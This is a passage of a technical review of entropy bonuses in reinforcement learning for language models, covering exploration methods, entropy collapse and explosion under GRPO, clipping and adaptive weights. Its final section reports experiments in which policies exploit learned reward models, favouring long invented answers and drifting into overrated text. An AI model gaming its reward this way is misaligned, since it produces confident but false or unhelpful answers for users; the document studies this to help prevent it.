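This first stage raises state entropy, the spread of situations that the robot reaches, rather than policy entropy. A robot that twitches its joints at random has high policy entropy but may never leave its starting place. The distinction matters less for a language model, where the situation is the text so far and every sequence of tokens produces a different text. Whole-answer entropy therefore equals the entropy of the finished texts, though entropy per token does not.

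*B-Pref* (2021) uses simulated human teachers to compare PEBBLE with PrefPPO, a similar method built on PPO. Both methods received the same pretraining, and in both the teacher labeled pairs on which several reward models disagreed. PEBBLE did better in most environments. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when the teacher could make mistakes.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) gives scores for both methods with different numbers of labels. These come from one set of its tests:

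| Labels | PEBBLE, correct labels | PEBBLE, some mistaken labels | PrefPPO, correct labels | PrefPPO, some mistaken labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Wrong labels lowered PEBBLE's score by about 21% with 20,000 labels and 43% with 2,500. The variation around these averages is large, but the pattern fits the argument that errors do the most harm when data are scarce. The entropy bonus did not make PEBBLE immune to wrong labels. Whether it reduced the damage is unknown, because the comparison did not vary α.

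RUNE (Liang et al., 2022) trains several reward models and gives the robot a bonus for behaviour on which their predictions differ. This directs exploration to behaviour whose reward is uncertain, which a policy entropy bonus does not do.

RIME instead changes how labels are handled. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it treats labels as correct when they agree closely with the reward model's predictions and flips some of those that do not. *RIME* (2024) reports tests with 30% of labels wrong, and another in which RIME used 100 labels from human non-experts to train a simulated one-legged robot to do consecutive backflips. RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE in that test. Since RIME builds on PEBBLE, this suggests that the improvement came from better handling of labels rather than more entropy.

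Such filters work well when every label has the same chance of being flipped. A bias shared across labelers could be harder to filter out. If 58% of labels favor a wrong answer because of its confident tone, the reward model learns to predict that preference, and the correct labels look like mistakes.

### Optimism in language models

Nobody can count how often a language model has tried each answer, because long answers almost never repeat. Xie and colleagues therefore propose XPO, which encourages exploration without counts. In each round, one answer comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Training then minimises

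$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \kappa\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

where ỹᵢ are the answers from the reference policy and κ is the weight on exploration. The second term pushes probability away from what the reference policy already tends to say and towards other answers. The DPO loss resists this push where many comparisons contradict it, so the policy has the most freedom where data are scarce.

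This approach is a form of optimism, which means acting as if untested options were as good as the data allow. The policy earns a high reward if an option is that good, and otherwise the new label corrects the estimate. Under assumptions that include Bradley–Terry preferences, Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs does not grow exponentially with 1/β, as it can for online DPO. It still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

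They tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter model over three rounds, with labels from a preference model rather than from people:

| Test | Before training | DPO, three rounds | XPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

The gains on the first two tests are about two points, and Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates by three or four. A simpler strategy, training on the best and worst of eight sampled answers, was also competitive. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, but needed four times as many generated answers.

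Some other optimism bonuses do not encourage exploration. Some methods train the reward model to fit the labels while also raising the highest total that a policy could earn under the KL penalty. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that this addition does not change the resulting policies. Adding the same constant to every score raises the total but leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so it does not push the policy toward new answers. With some penalties other than KL, the bonus favours answers that the reference policy already gives often.

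Their own bonus is larger for answers that are rare under the reference policy, and they report that its best version outperformed several earlier methods, including XPO. But rarity is only a rough guide to uncertainty, because meaningless text is also rare, and an answer can remain rare under the reference policy after people have judged it many times.

### Measuring the reward model's uncertainty

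A more direct approach is to estimate the uncertainty of each reward model score. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of doing this. Two train several versions of part of the model and measure how much their scores differ. A third gets a similar spread by randomly switching off parts of one model. The fourth keeps the language model fixed and calculates how well the training comparisons determine a final scoring layer. Its uncertainty estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of similar comparisons, so, unlike entropy, it distinguishes a score based on two labels from one based on 1,000.

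However, disagreement between reward models can be misleading. Bradley–Terry training ignores any constant added to all of a model's scores, so two models can agree on every reward gap while one scores every answer five points higher. The researchers add a term that keeps scores centred on zero, so that such an offset isn't mistaken for uncertainty.

No method performed best in every case. Results depended heavily on the size of the model and on whether it had already been trained as a reward model. The researchers did not test the estimates in reinforcement learning, so a good score in this comparison does not guarantee better exploration.

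Developers also have to decide whether the uncertainty estimate should encourage or discourage an answer. Uncertainty is a reason to try an answer if they can collect more labels, but a reason to avoid it if the reward model is final, since a high score may be a mistake that nobody will correct. Some of the papers that *RewardUQ* surveys add a bonus for uncertainty, and others subtract a penalty. An entropy bonus does neither, because it treats well-tested and untested answers alike.

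### What the plain bonus still offers

The main argument for the entropy bonus is that it needs no estimate of uncertainty, so it adds little computation and cannot fail because an estimate was wrong. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that maximum-entropy methods are easy to use with large neural networks and can perform extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty. They leave open whether K-learning can be extended to such settings.

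The bonus also keeps every answer reachable, as long as rewards are finite. With the three indifferent judges, training might stop when the mistaken reward gap reaches 3. At α = 1, the policy still gives the rejected answer about 47 times in 1,000, and new labels would soon show that people are divided. At α = 0.1, it gives that answer about once in ten trillion samples, so in practice the answer will never be seen. The policy can also stop producing the rejected answer in practice if its entropy falls too far during training.

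Even at α = 1, the correction depends on collecting new labels. InstructGPT's recipe trains the policy against a fixed reward model, which gives the rejected answer the same low score no matter how often the policy produces it.

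## Why entropy collapses or explodes, and how the weight is controlled

An entropy bonus helps the model to keep sampling rejected answers, but only while the policy has some entropy left. In many training runs, entropy falls almost to zero while the model still has much to learn, and a bonus large enough to prevent this can raise entropy until the model writes gibberish. Nearly all the research on these failures uses mathematics, programming or tool-use tasks, where a program checks whether the model succeeded, and only part of that research applies to rewards learned from people's preferences.

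Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### Why reinforcing good answers lowers entropy

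Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a formula for how one update changes entropy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, restate it for whole answers. With A for the advantage and η for the size of the step, it is

$$H(\pi_{\text{new}}) - H(\pi_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

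Entropy falls when likely answers get above-average rewards and rises when unlikely ones do. With two answers, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is p(1−p) times the log-odds times the gap in advantage. Suppose a policy gives one answer 80% probability, and that answer's reward is 1.39 higher than the other's. The covariance is 0.16 × 1.39 × 1.39 ≈ 0.31, so a step of size 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.03 nats, from 0.50 to 0.47. If the unlikely answer's reward were higher by the same amount, the step would raise entropy by about 0.03 nats.

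An entropy bonus changes the gap in advantage to Δr − αd, so the covariance vanishes at the familiar balance point, d = Δr/α.

A language model usually starts reinforcement learning with good answers already fairly likely, so the covariance between an answer's probability and its advantage is positive, and each update makes those answers even more likely. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, traced most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. They also found that entropy fell further when the training problems were more alike, and faster when the algorithm made several updates from each batch of answers.

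Entropy collapse matters because it slows learning almost to a stop. Shen proves that the norm of the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's whole-answer entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy barely responds to its reward. The factor p(1−p) already implied this for two answers.

### Whether lower entropy brings higher scores

Cui and colleagues also fitted a relationship between entropy and test scores, in which scores rise steadily as entropy falls. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as approximately linear. If this relationship held generally, a model could improve only by losing entropy, and a bonus that preserved entropy would lower its scores.

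Jin and colleagues found no such general rule. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, on mathematics problems and compared its per-token entropy during training with its scores on seven tests. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| Test | Average score over 64 attempts | At least one of 64 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
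| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On the mathematics tests, entropy mostly correlates weakly with the average score. It correlates more clearly with the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, which fits the idea that entropy measures variety. The large negative correlation for programming may exist only because programming scores rose during training while entropy fell.

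Better evidence comes from a direct intervention, in which Jin and colleagues ran the same training with a bonus that held entropy near its starting level. Without a bonus, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly, then levelled off as entropy collapsed. The run with the bonus kept improving and overtook it.

They also found that collapse went together with overconfidence. Before training, the model generally gave correct answers a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. The effect was worst with an entropy weight of −0.001, which rewards certainty, and grew milder at 0, 0.001 and 0.002. This test measures how well the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, but not whether answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

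### How noise alone can settle a policy

The covariance formula describes the average push from the reward and leaves out chance. Take a policy with two answers and a reward of +1 or −1 that depends on a coin flip, whatever the answer. If the policy samples the first answer, the update moves the log-odds d up or down by η(1−p). If it samples the second, the move is ηp. Up and down are equally likely, so the average change is zero, but the average squared change is

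$$\eta^2\big[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\big] = \eta^2\,p(1-p)$$

The log-odds therefore take a random walk. Suppose many runs start at 50/50 with η = 0.1. After 1,000 sampled answers, the average log-odds across runs are still zero, but their standard deviation is about 1.4, so a run one standard deviation from the average has an 80/20 split. Some runs favour coffee and others tea, though the reward favoured neither. The steps shrink as a policy approaches certainty, so a policy that drifts there tends to stay for a long time.

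The effect on average entropy depends on where the policy stands. To second order, one random step changes it by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 p^2(1-p)^2\,\big[1 + (1-2p)\,d\big]$$

When p is between 17.6% and 82.4%, the bracket is positive and noise lowers entropy on average. Outside that range, noise raises entropy on average, because a nearly certain policy gains more entropy from a step toward uncertainty than it loses from an equal step toward certainty. Chen and colleagues derive the same range for a slightly different update. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that zero-mean updates with nonzero variance lower expected entropy wherever entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters. For two answers, that condition gives the same range.

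Huang and colleagues tested the idea by repeatedly training a model on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every answer. Entropy fell even though no answer was better than another. They then gave every answer a reward of −1. Their theorem still predicts a fall on average, even though penalising the likeliest answers most often might be expected to spread the policy out. The occasional drops in entropy were especially sharp. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline such as the group's average reward reduces the noise in each update. Runs that did so lost less entropy and reached a similar final training reward.

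This kind of drift could explain some of the runs in which GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded "1" and "2" equally but the model ended up writing only one of them.

A bonus pulls the log-odds back towards zero, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the noise. Let s² be the variance of the random part of the reward. If the steps are small and no answer is truly better, the long-run density of the log-odds is proportional to

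$$\frac{\exp\!\big(-\alpha d^2/(\eta s^2)\big)}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator comes from the bonus and is greatest at an even split. The denominator raises the density near certainty, because the policy moves slowly there. The density has a single peak at 50/50 if α is greater than ηs²/4, and otherwise one peak on each side. For coin-flip rewards and η = 0.1, this threshold is α = 0.025. At α = 0.01, the peaks are where the policy gives one answer or the other a probability of about 99.3%. The weight needed to prevent accidental certainty therefore depends on the step size and the noise, so a developer cannot determine it from the reward scale alone.

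### How clipping turns noise into collapse

GRPO and PPO limit how far one batch of answers can move the policy. They stop reinforcing a token once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times its old value, and stop suppressing it once its probability falls below 1 − ε times that value. The upper limit allows rare tokens a much smaller absolute gain. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%.

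Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with and without these clipping limits. The covariance formula predicts no change in entropy, because the reward is independent of the answer. Entropy rose without clipping and fell steadily with it, even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The rise fits their calculation for policies that already strongly favour a few tokens, and it means that noise alone does not guarantee collapse in a language model.

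In the same experiments, accuracy did not consistently track entropy. Without clipping, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of training on coin-flip rewards, but at around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply. On harder problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with no clear trend. Chen and colleagues conclude that concentrating a policy helps when it already puts most of its probability on correct answers, but can otherwise lock in mistakes.

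### Why one fixed weight misses

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from the French AI company Mistral, gives the clearest example of a fixed weight failing. When the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with an entropy bonus, entropy fell on mathematics problems but exploded on a mixture of mathematics and programming, even though the weight was the same. They dropped the bonus and controlled entropy through the upper clipping limit instead.

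A fixed weight can fail this way because the strength of the reward gradient depends on the training problems and changes as the model learns. In GRPO, if every sampled answer to a prompt is right, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and the bonus flattens the policy with no reward gradient to counter it. Rastogi and colleagues remove such groups from their training batches, so this is unlikely to explain their result. However, they had also dropped the KL penalty. Without it, the policy that maximizes the reward plus the bonus can produce gibberish, so an entropy explosion may be the result of optimizing the objective correctly.

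Shen found that with a constant weight, entropy was stable at first but swung widely from around step 175. Test scores stopped improving at about the same time.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports both entropy collapse and entropy explosion in one project, a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model. Without entropy control, per-token entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, the answers in each group became more alike, and learning stalled. With a large bonus, entropy exploded and the agent produced incoherent text. The book is inconsistent about the run with a smaller bonus, describing a return to collapse in one chapter and a slower explosion in an appendix table.

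Verma concludes that a fixed bonus of this kind has no stable setting. Two bonus runs on one task are too few to establish this, and Jin and colleagues found that weights of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced collapse on mathematics.

### Entropy that erupts without a bonus

Entropy can also surge without an entropy bonus. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents to do household tasks in a text-based world and to shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell while the agents learned the required action format, then shot up, subsided and shot up again. The training objective they analyse contains no entropy bonus.

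They attribute the surge to the similarity between successful and failed attempts. Two attempts at the same purchase may share nearly every step and differ in one wrong choice. When training makes the failed attempt less likely, it also makes the shared steps less likely, so the successful attempt loses probability too. Entropy then rises, as the covariance formula implies, because the most likely attempts are losing probability. As the policy spreads out, its attempts become more varied and interfere less with one another, so the successful ones regain probability. The policy then concentrates again, and the cycle repeats.

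During entropy eruptions, the agents repeated sentences more often and selected product features that did not appear on the page. Some of these behaviors persisted after entropy fell.

Li and colleagues propose SEAL, which adds a term to every training step that pushes the model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts apart. It raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.81 percentage points on the household tasks and 3.13 on shopping. For a Llama model whose training had collapsed, it raised the success rate from 0% to 79.69%. SEAL adds no computation when the finished model is in use.

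Verma's search agent also acts over several steps, so the bonus may not have been the only cause of its explosion.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Since the right weight changes during training, several methods adjust it automatically. Jin and colleagues use a rule from He and colleagues (2025) that applies the bonus only when per-token entropy is below a threshold δ. A stored coefficient rises by a fixed amount at each step below δ and falls by the same amount at each step at or above it. They set δ by measuring the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training. Entropy still dropped sharply at first, because the coefficient needed time to grow, but then recovered and hovered around δ. The rule adds another setting to choose, δ, and the model's starting entropy is not necessarily the right value for it.

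Shen's method, AEnt, uses a range instead of a single threshold. The weight rises in proportion to the shortfall when entropy is below the range and falls in proportion to the excess when entropy is above it. In one setting the range was 0.15 to 0.24 nats per token and the adjustment rate was 0.002, so an entropy of 0.10 would raise the weight by 0.0001 at that step. The weight had to stay between 0.0006 and 0.009 so that a sudden swing in entropy couldn't make it extreme.

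AEnt also calculates entropy over only the more likely tokens. At each position, it drops the least likely tokens, a third of them in this setting, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Shen argues that ordinary entropy pulls the policy towards every token in the vocabulary, though hardly any are useful. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, an ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when fewer than five were. AEnt's clamped bonus helped even with fewer than five. But dropping a third of a 50,000-token vocabulary leaves over 33,000 tokens, so the clamp only reduces the pull towards useless ones.

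The table averages Shen's scores over six mathematics tests. The last two columns give the computing time each method needed to match plain GRPO's best score and to reach its own best:

| Model and method | Average score | GPU-hours to match GRPO's best | GPU-hours to own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 45.0% | 57 | 57 |
| Same model, fixed bonus | 45.2% | 49 | 52 |
| Same model, AEnt | 46.8% | 35 | 69 |
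| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 61.6% | 237 | 237 |
| Same model, fixed bonus | 62.5% | 215 | 238 |
| Same model, AEnt | 64.4% | 186 | 275 |

AEnt gained two to three percentage points over GRPO, and each step took 7% to 9% more computing time. The adaptive weight may account for little of the gain. When Shen kept the clamp but held the weight constant, test scores stayed about the same, but entropy exploded midway through training and the answers grew longer, with repetitive reasoning.

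### Changing the clipping limits

Raising the upper clipping limit is simpler because it adds no term to the objective. This method, called Clip-Higher, comes from the DAPO training recipe. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.28 lets a token with 1% probability rise to 1.28% in a batch instead of 1.2%. The difference is small, but it compounds over many updates, so the probability of rare, useful tokens can grow faster.

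Jin and colleagues compared several clipping settings on mathematics. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 prevented collapse and increased entropy during training. Changing the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.28 let unlikely tokens lose probability faster and caused the worst collapse, while tightening it to 0.12 preserved more entropy than the default. Without clipping, entropy still fell, but it stayed higher than under every other setting except the raised upper limit. Clipping therefore contributes to collapse under real rewards as well as random ones, but real rewards are enough to lower entropy without it.

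Rastogi and colleagues found that raising the limit was more reliable than adding an entropy bonus. The raised limit maintained entropy on mathematics and let it fall gradually on the mixture of mathematics and programming, where the bonus had made it explode. However, they had to keep adjusting the limit by hand, between 0.26 and 0.28, to hold entropy steady. In Verma's project, raising the limit only delayed collapse. Jin and colleagues found that with the higher limit, making more updates from each batch made entropy rise faster, so the right limit depends on other training settings.

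Clipping affects how quickly probabilities change without changing the objective. Raising the clipping limit can therefore slow the policy's approach to certainty, but it doesn't make the policy stop at a calibrated level of confidence.

### Treating some tokens differently

A few tokens with both high probability and high advantage contribute most to the covariance, so Cui and colleagues proposed limiting the updates on those tokens. One variant, Clip-Cov, calculates each token's contribution and skips the update on a tiny share of the tokens that contribute most. Verma used it for the fifth version of the search agent, skipping about two tokens in 10,000, with no entropy bonus and an upper clipping limit of 0.28. Entropy swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts and drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64, without collapsing or exploding.

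That run also used a reward function that rewarded good search habits only when the answer was right. Entropy also didn't collapse in another run that used the same reward without Clip-Cov, so the reward may explain part of the result, although accuracy fluctuated in that second run. Clip-Cov also adds settings that do not transfer well, and Verma lists different values for different projects. Verma also reports that in another run the agent's answers later became too short.

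*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes a method that favours uncertain tokens by adding a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. Words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, as do passages where a model checks or corrects itself. The method treats the entropy term as a constant, so it strengthens the update on uncertain tokens without directly training the policy to be more random. It also leads to longer chains of reasoning, which take more compute to generate.

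Jin and colleagues propose Positive-Advantage Reweighting, which changes the weight of tokens with positive advantages in the loss, because those tokens drive most of the entropy collapse. They report that the method regulates entropy while keeping performance competitive.

If control fails, developers can go back to a saved copy of the model. In Verma's experiments, the agent's number of search steps became erratic about 15 training steps before its reward fell. Verma recommends saving a copy when the number of steps per task exceeds 1.5 times its normal level, then lowering the learning rate or limiting high-covariance tokens. The threshold is a rule of thumb from one project. Going back discards the training done since the copy was saved, and the failure may happen again if the settings stay the same.

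### When falling entropy is healthy

A model that learns to avoid mistakes should lose some entropy. Huang and colleagues show this by splitting whole-answer entropy into parts. Let ρ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and let H⁺ and H⁻ be the entropy among correct and incorrect answers. Then

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}, \qquad h(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

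There are usually more ways to be wrong than right, and in their experiments H⁻ was typically several times H⁺. Suppose H⁺ is 20 nats and H⁻ is 60. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% while H⁺ and H⁻ stay the same, total entropy falls from 48.6 to 28.5 nats, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Since h(ρ) is never more than 0.69 nats, entropy falls almost in a straight line as accuracy rises. This may explain much of the link that Cui and colleagues found between entropy and scores, even if lower entropy doesn't cause better scores.

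The damage comes from a fall in H⁺, because the model loses ways to be right. Total entropy doesn't show this loss, so detecting it requires repeated attempts. If the average score rises while the chance of at least one success in many attempts falls, the model is probably losing useful variety. Jin and colleagues saw this pattern when they made more updates from each batch.

To address this problem, Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers but lets their total probability grow. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty and allowed higher accuracy. It works only if a program can identify the correct answers.

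Scores on two question sets rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points while entropy fell slowly in the fifth run, and Verma argues from this that the slow fall was useful. But each set had only about 36 questions, and both gains are smaller than the margin of error of about 16 points that Verma gives for sets of that size, so they may be due to chance.

### What carries over to preference rewards

The covariance formula applies to any reward, because its derivation uses only the advantage. Collapse may be harder to stop under a learned reward. When every answer in a group is correct, a checkable reward gives them all the same score, so it stops pushing the policy toward any of them. A reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, so training keeps pushing the policy toward one of two equally good answers, and entropy keeps falling.

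Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse. Suppose a large group contains two answers, with a share p of the first. The standard deviation of the rewards is Δr√(p(1−p)), so after the division the gap in advantage is

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta r\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The reward gap has cancelled out, so a 51/49 preference pushes the policy as hard as a 99/1 preference. If the program adds the entropy bonus after this division, the forces balance when d√(p(1−p)) = 1/α. The left side is never more than about 0.66, so when α is below about 1.5 the forces cannot balance, and the policy moves toward certainty however evenly people are split. At α = 2, a policy that starts at 50/50 settles at about 76% for the preferred answer, whatever the size of the preference. The weight α = 1 no longer reproduces people's preferences. Dividing by the standard deviation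 of a whole batch, as Rastogi and colleagues do, keeps large preferences larger than small ones, but α then has to be adjusted to the batch's scale.

The results on random rewards apply less directly to a fixed reward model, which repeats its mistakes. Those mistakes push the policy steadily in one direction instead of averaging out. The coin-flip experiments are closer to a system in which a different unreliable judge scores each new answer.

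Clipping limits and adaptive weights can be used with any reward, but their targets are no longer justified when people simply prefer different things, because there is no accuracy to monitor. If people split 80/20 between coffee and tea, the policy's entropy should fall from 0.69 to 0.50 nats, and any further fall is overconfidence. An adaptive weight would stop the fall at 0.50 only if the developer already knew the split and set the target to match. With a target of 0.20 nats, the weight would settle at α ≈ 0.47 and the policy would give the majority answer 95% of the time. A real training run has thousands of prompts but a single target for their average entropy, so a weight that keeps the average steady can still leave the policy too certain on questions that divide people and too random on questions where they agree.

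## What happened when the bonus was tested against a learned reward model

A learned reward model makes mistakes that a policy can exploit. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives an example from a reward model trained on human comparisons in Chinese. For a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, the model scored a long answer full of invented facts much higher than a shorter, accurate one. Reinforcement learning makes answers like the invented one more likely, and an entropy bonus is supposed to limit the damage by keeping the policy from concentrating probability on them.

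In earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, one model trained with a plain entropy bonus produced gibberish. Çağatan and Akgün ran a much larger test, with three model sizes and more than 40 training configurations, and found that the bonus did not reliably prevent overoptimisation.

### How researchers measure overoptimisation

Overoptimisation usually begins partway through a run. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes outside evaluations that improve, peak and then decline. Late in such a run, the policy may write long, confident but unhelpful answers, or repeat rare tokens that happen to score well.

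Detecting the peak requires a measure of true quality, and asking people about every answer is expensive. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The researchers can then score the policy's answers with the gold model to see whether they really improved. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation at every proxy size and amount of data, though larger proxies and more data reduced it.

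Gao and colleagues also cast some doubt on the KL penalty. In one experiment, the penalty did not change how the gold score varied with the policy's distance from the reference policy, so stopping training early would have worked just as well. They trust this finding less than their others because it was sensitive to training settings.

### The summarisation experiments

Çağatan and Akgün trained three open Pythia models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Much of the earlier work on overoptimisation and preference training uses the same dataset. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, picked the trained model's summary over a reference summary.

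The test runs added the entropy bonus, divided by length, to the reward and covered six entropy weights. The comparison runs used an ordinary KL penalty with the same algorithm and training code.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered far more than the entropy weight:

| Model | Bonus at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | Bonus at lower learning rates | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
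| 1B | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ and better than the starting model, but about as good with α = 0 | Effective at 10⁻⁶ |
| 2.8B | Overoptimised | Overoptimised at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, and no better than the starting model | Stable and effective at 10⁻⁶ |
| 6.9B | Overoptimised | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable, and close to the reference policy |

The 1B model's result at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ is the strongest evidence against the bonus. Training worked, but about equally well without the bonus, so the success came from the small updates. In the 2.8B model, all six bonus weights failed at both of the lower learning rates, even though a KL penalty succeeded with updates at least ten times as large.

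Oddly, the 2.8B model did worse than both the 1B and 6.9B models. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain part of this pattern. The 2.8B runs also collapsed after moving distances from their reference policy at which the 1B and 6.9B runs did not, so a developer could not have used one model's safe distance to choose settings for another.

### Why the policy kept drifting

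In the successful KL runs, the policy moved away from the reference quickly at first and then slowly. With the bonus, each update tended to move the policy further than the one before, even in runs that looked healthy early on and despite the lower learning rates.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to a KL penalty's restoring force, which the bonus lacks. Suppose the policy gives a nonsensical token a probability of 10%, while the reference policy gives it one in a million. Without the division by length, the KL penalty subtracts 11.5β from the reward when the policy writes that token, and the bonus adds 2.3α. Now suppose the policy has also cut the probability of a sensible token from the reference policy's 50% to 10%. When the policy writes that token, the KL penalty adds 1.6β, which pulls the policy back toward the reference, while the bonus adds the same 2.3α as it did for the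 nonsensical token.

The bonus itself pushes the policy towards a uniform distribution over all possible strings, almost none of which are summaries. As the policy spreads out, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, where its errors are likely to be larger. The policy can then gain both from the bonus and from errors that overrate its outputs.

The training records fit this account. The entropy bonus fell over time in the stable runs and rose in the overoptimised ones. However, the rise could also be a symptom of overoptimisation, since a model whose text has become incoherent may spread probability more evenly across the possible next tokens at every step.

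To test whether the bonus was a cause of the failure, Çağatan and Akgün reversed its sign, so that the reward favoured low entropy. The 1B model then avoided overoptimisation at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the ordinary bonus had failed, and its win rates were competitive. This is the best evidence that the bonus itself contributed to the failure. But the reversed bonus may have worked by keeping the policy roughly close to the reference policy. Training starts from the reference policy, so both policies at first assign high probability to the same text, and rewarding that text keeps them close.

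Reversing the direction of the entropy term did not fix the 2.8B model. Small weights on the term stalled learning, and larger ones led to overoptimisation about as bad as before. The term's direction therefore cannot fully explain the failure at that size.

A second control tested whether the algorithm's large updates were the problem, in which case tighter clipping should have helped. It cut the clipping range for the 2.8B model to 0.0001, compared with the usual 0.2, but the policy still drifted faster and faster and ended up overoptimised.

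### What the comparison leaves open

These results show that an entropy bonus is a poor replacement for a KL penalty. Every run used either a separate bonus or a KL penalty, so the results don't show what happens when a developer adds a bonus to a KL penalty, as Slocum and colleagues recommend. The successful runs did have an entropy bonus, because a KL penalty contains one, along with a term that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

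The two terms also differed in size, because the KL penalty was a sum over the answer's tokens and the bonus was an average. For a 50-token summary, the bonus would need α = 2.5 to match the entropy term within a KL penalty of weight 0.05. The experiment therefore changed the strength of the entropy term as well as removing the anchor. A stronger bonus would probably not have helped, because without an anchor it would push the model harder towards random text.

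Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge other limits. They used one task and one family of models, and a language model judged the summaries. They tried to add a second dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, but dropped it because they could not get standard DPO to work on it. They call their explanation correlational. They also argue that their main claims rest on training measurements rather than win rates, and that a collapse at all six weights is too consistent to be due to chance. That argument is convincing for the 2.8B model on this task, but it applies less clearly to larger modern models, whose reward models may be harder to exploit.

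### A case where the bonus held training steady

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* reports a more favourable result. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model with PPO against a reward model and compared ways of restraining the policy. Several methods steadied training for a while, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept it stable for long. They still recommend the KL penalty, because the entropy bonus had no obvious advantage and its success depended heavily on its settings and on details of the code.

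This does not necessarily contradict Çağatan and Akgün. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, between the rates at which their 1B model succeeded and failed. PPO usually adds the bonus to the loss, so the bonus may also have taken a different form. Nobody has compared the two forms on the same model and reward, so it is unclear whether the form explains the different outcomes.

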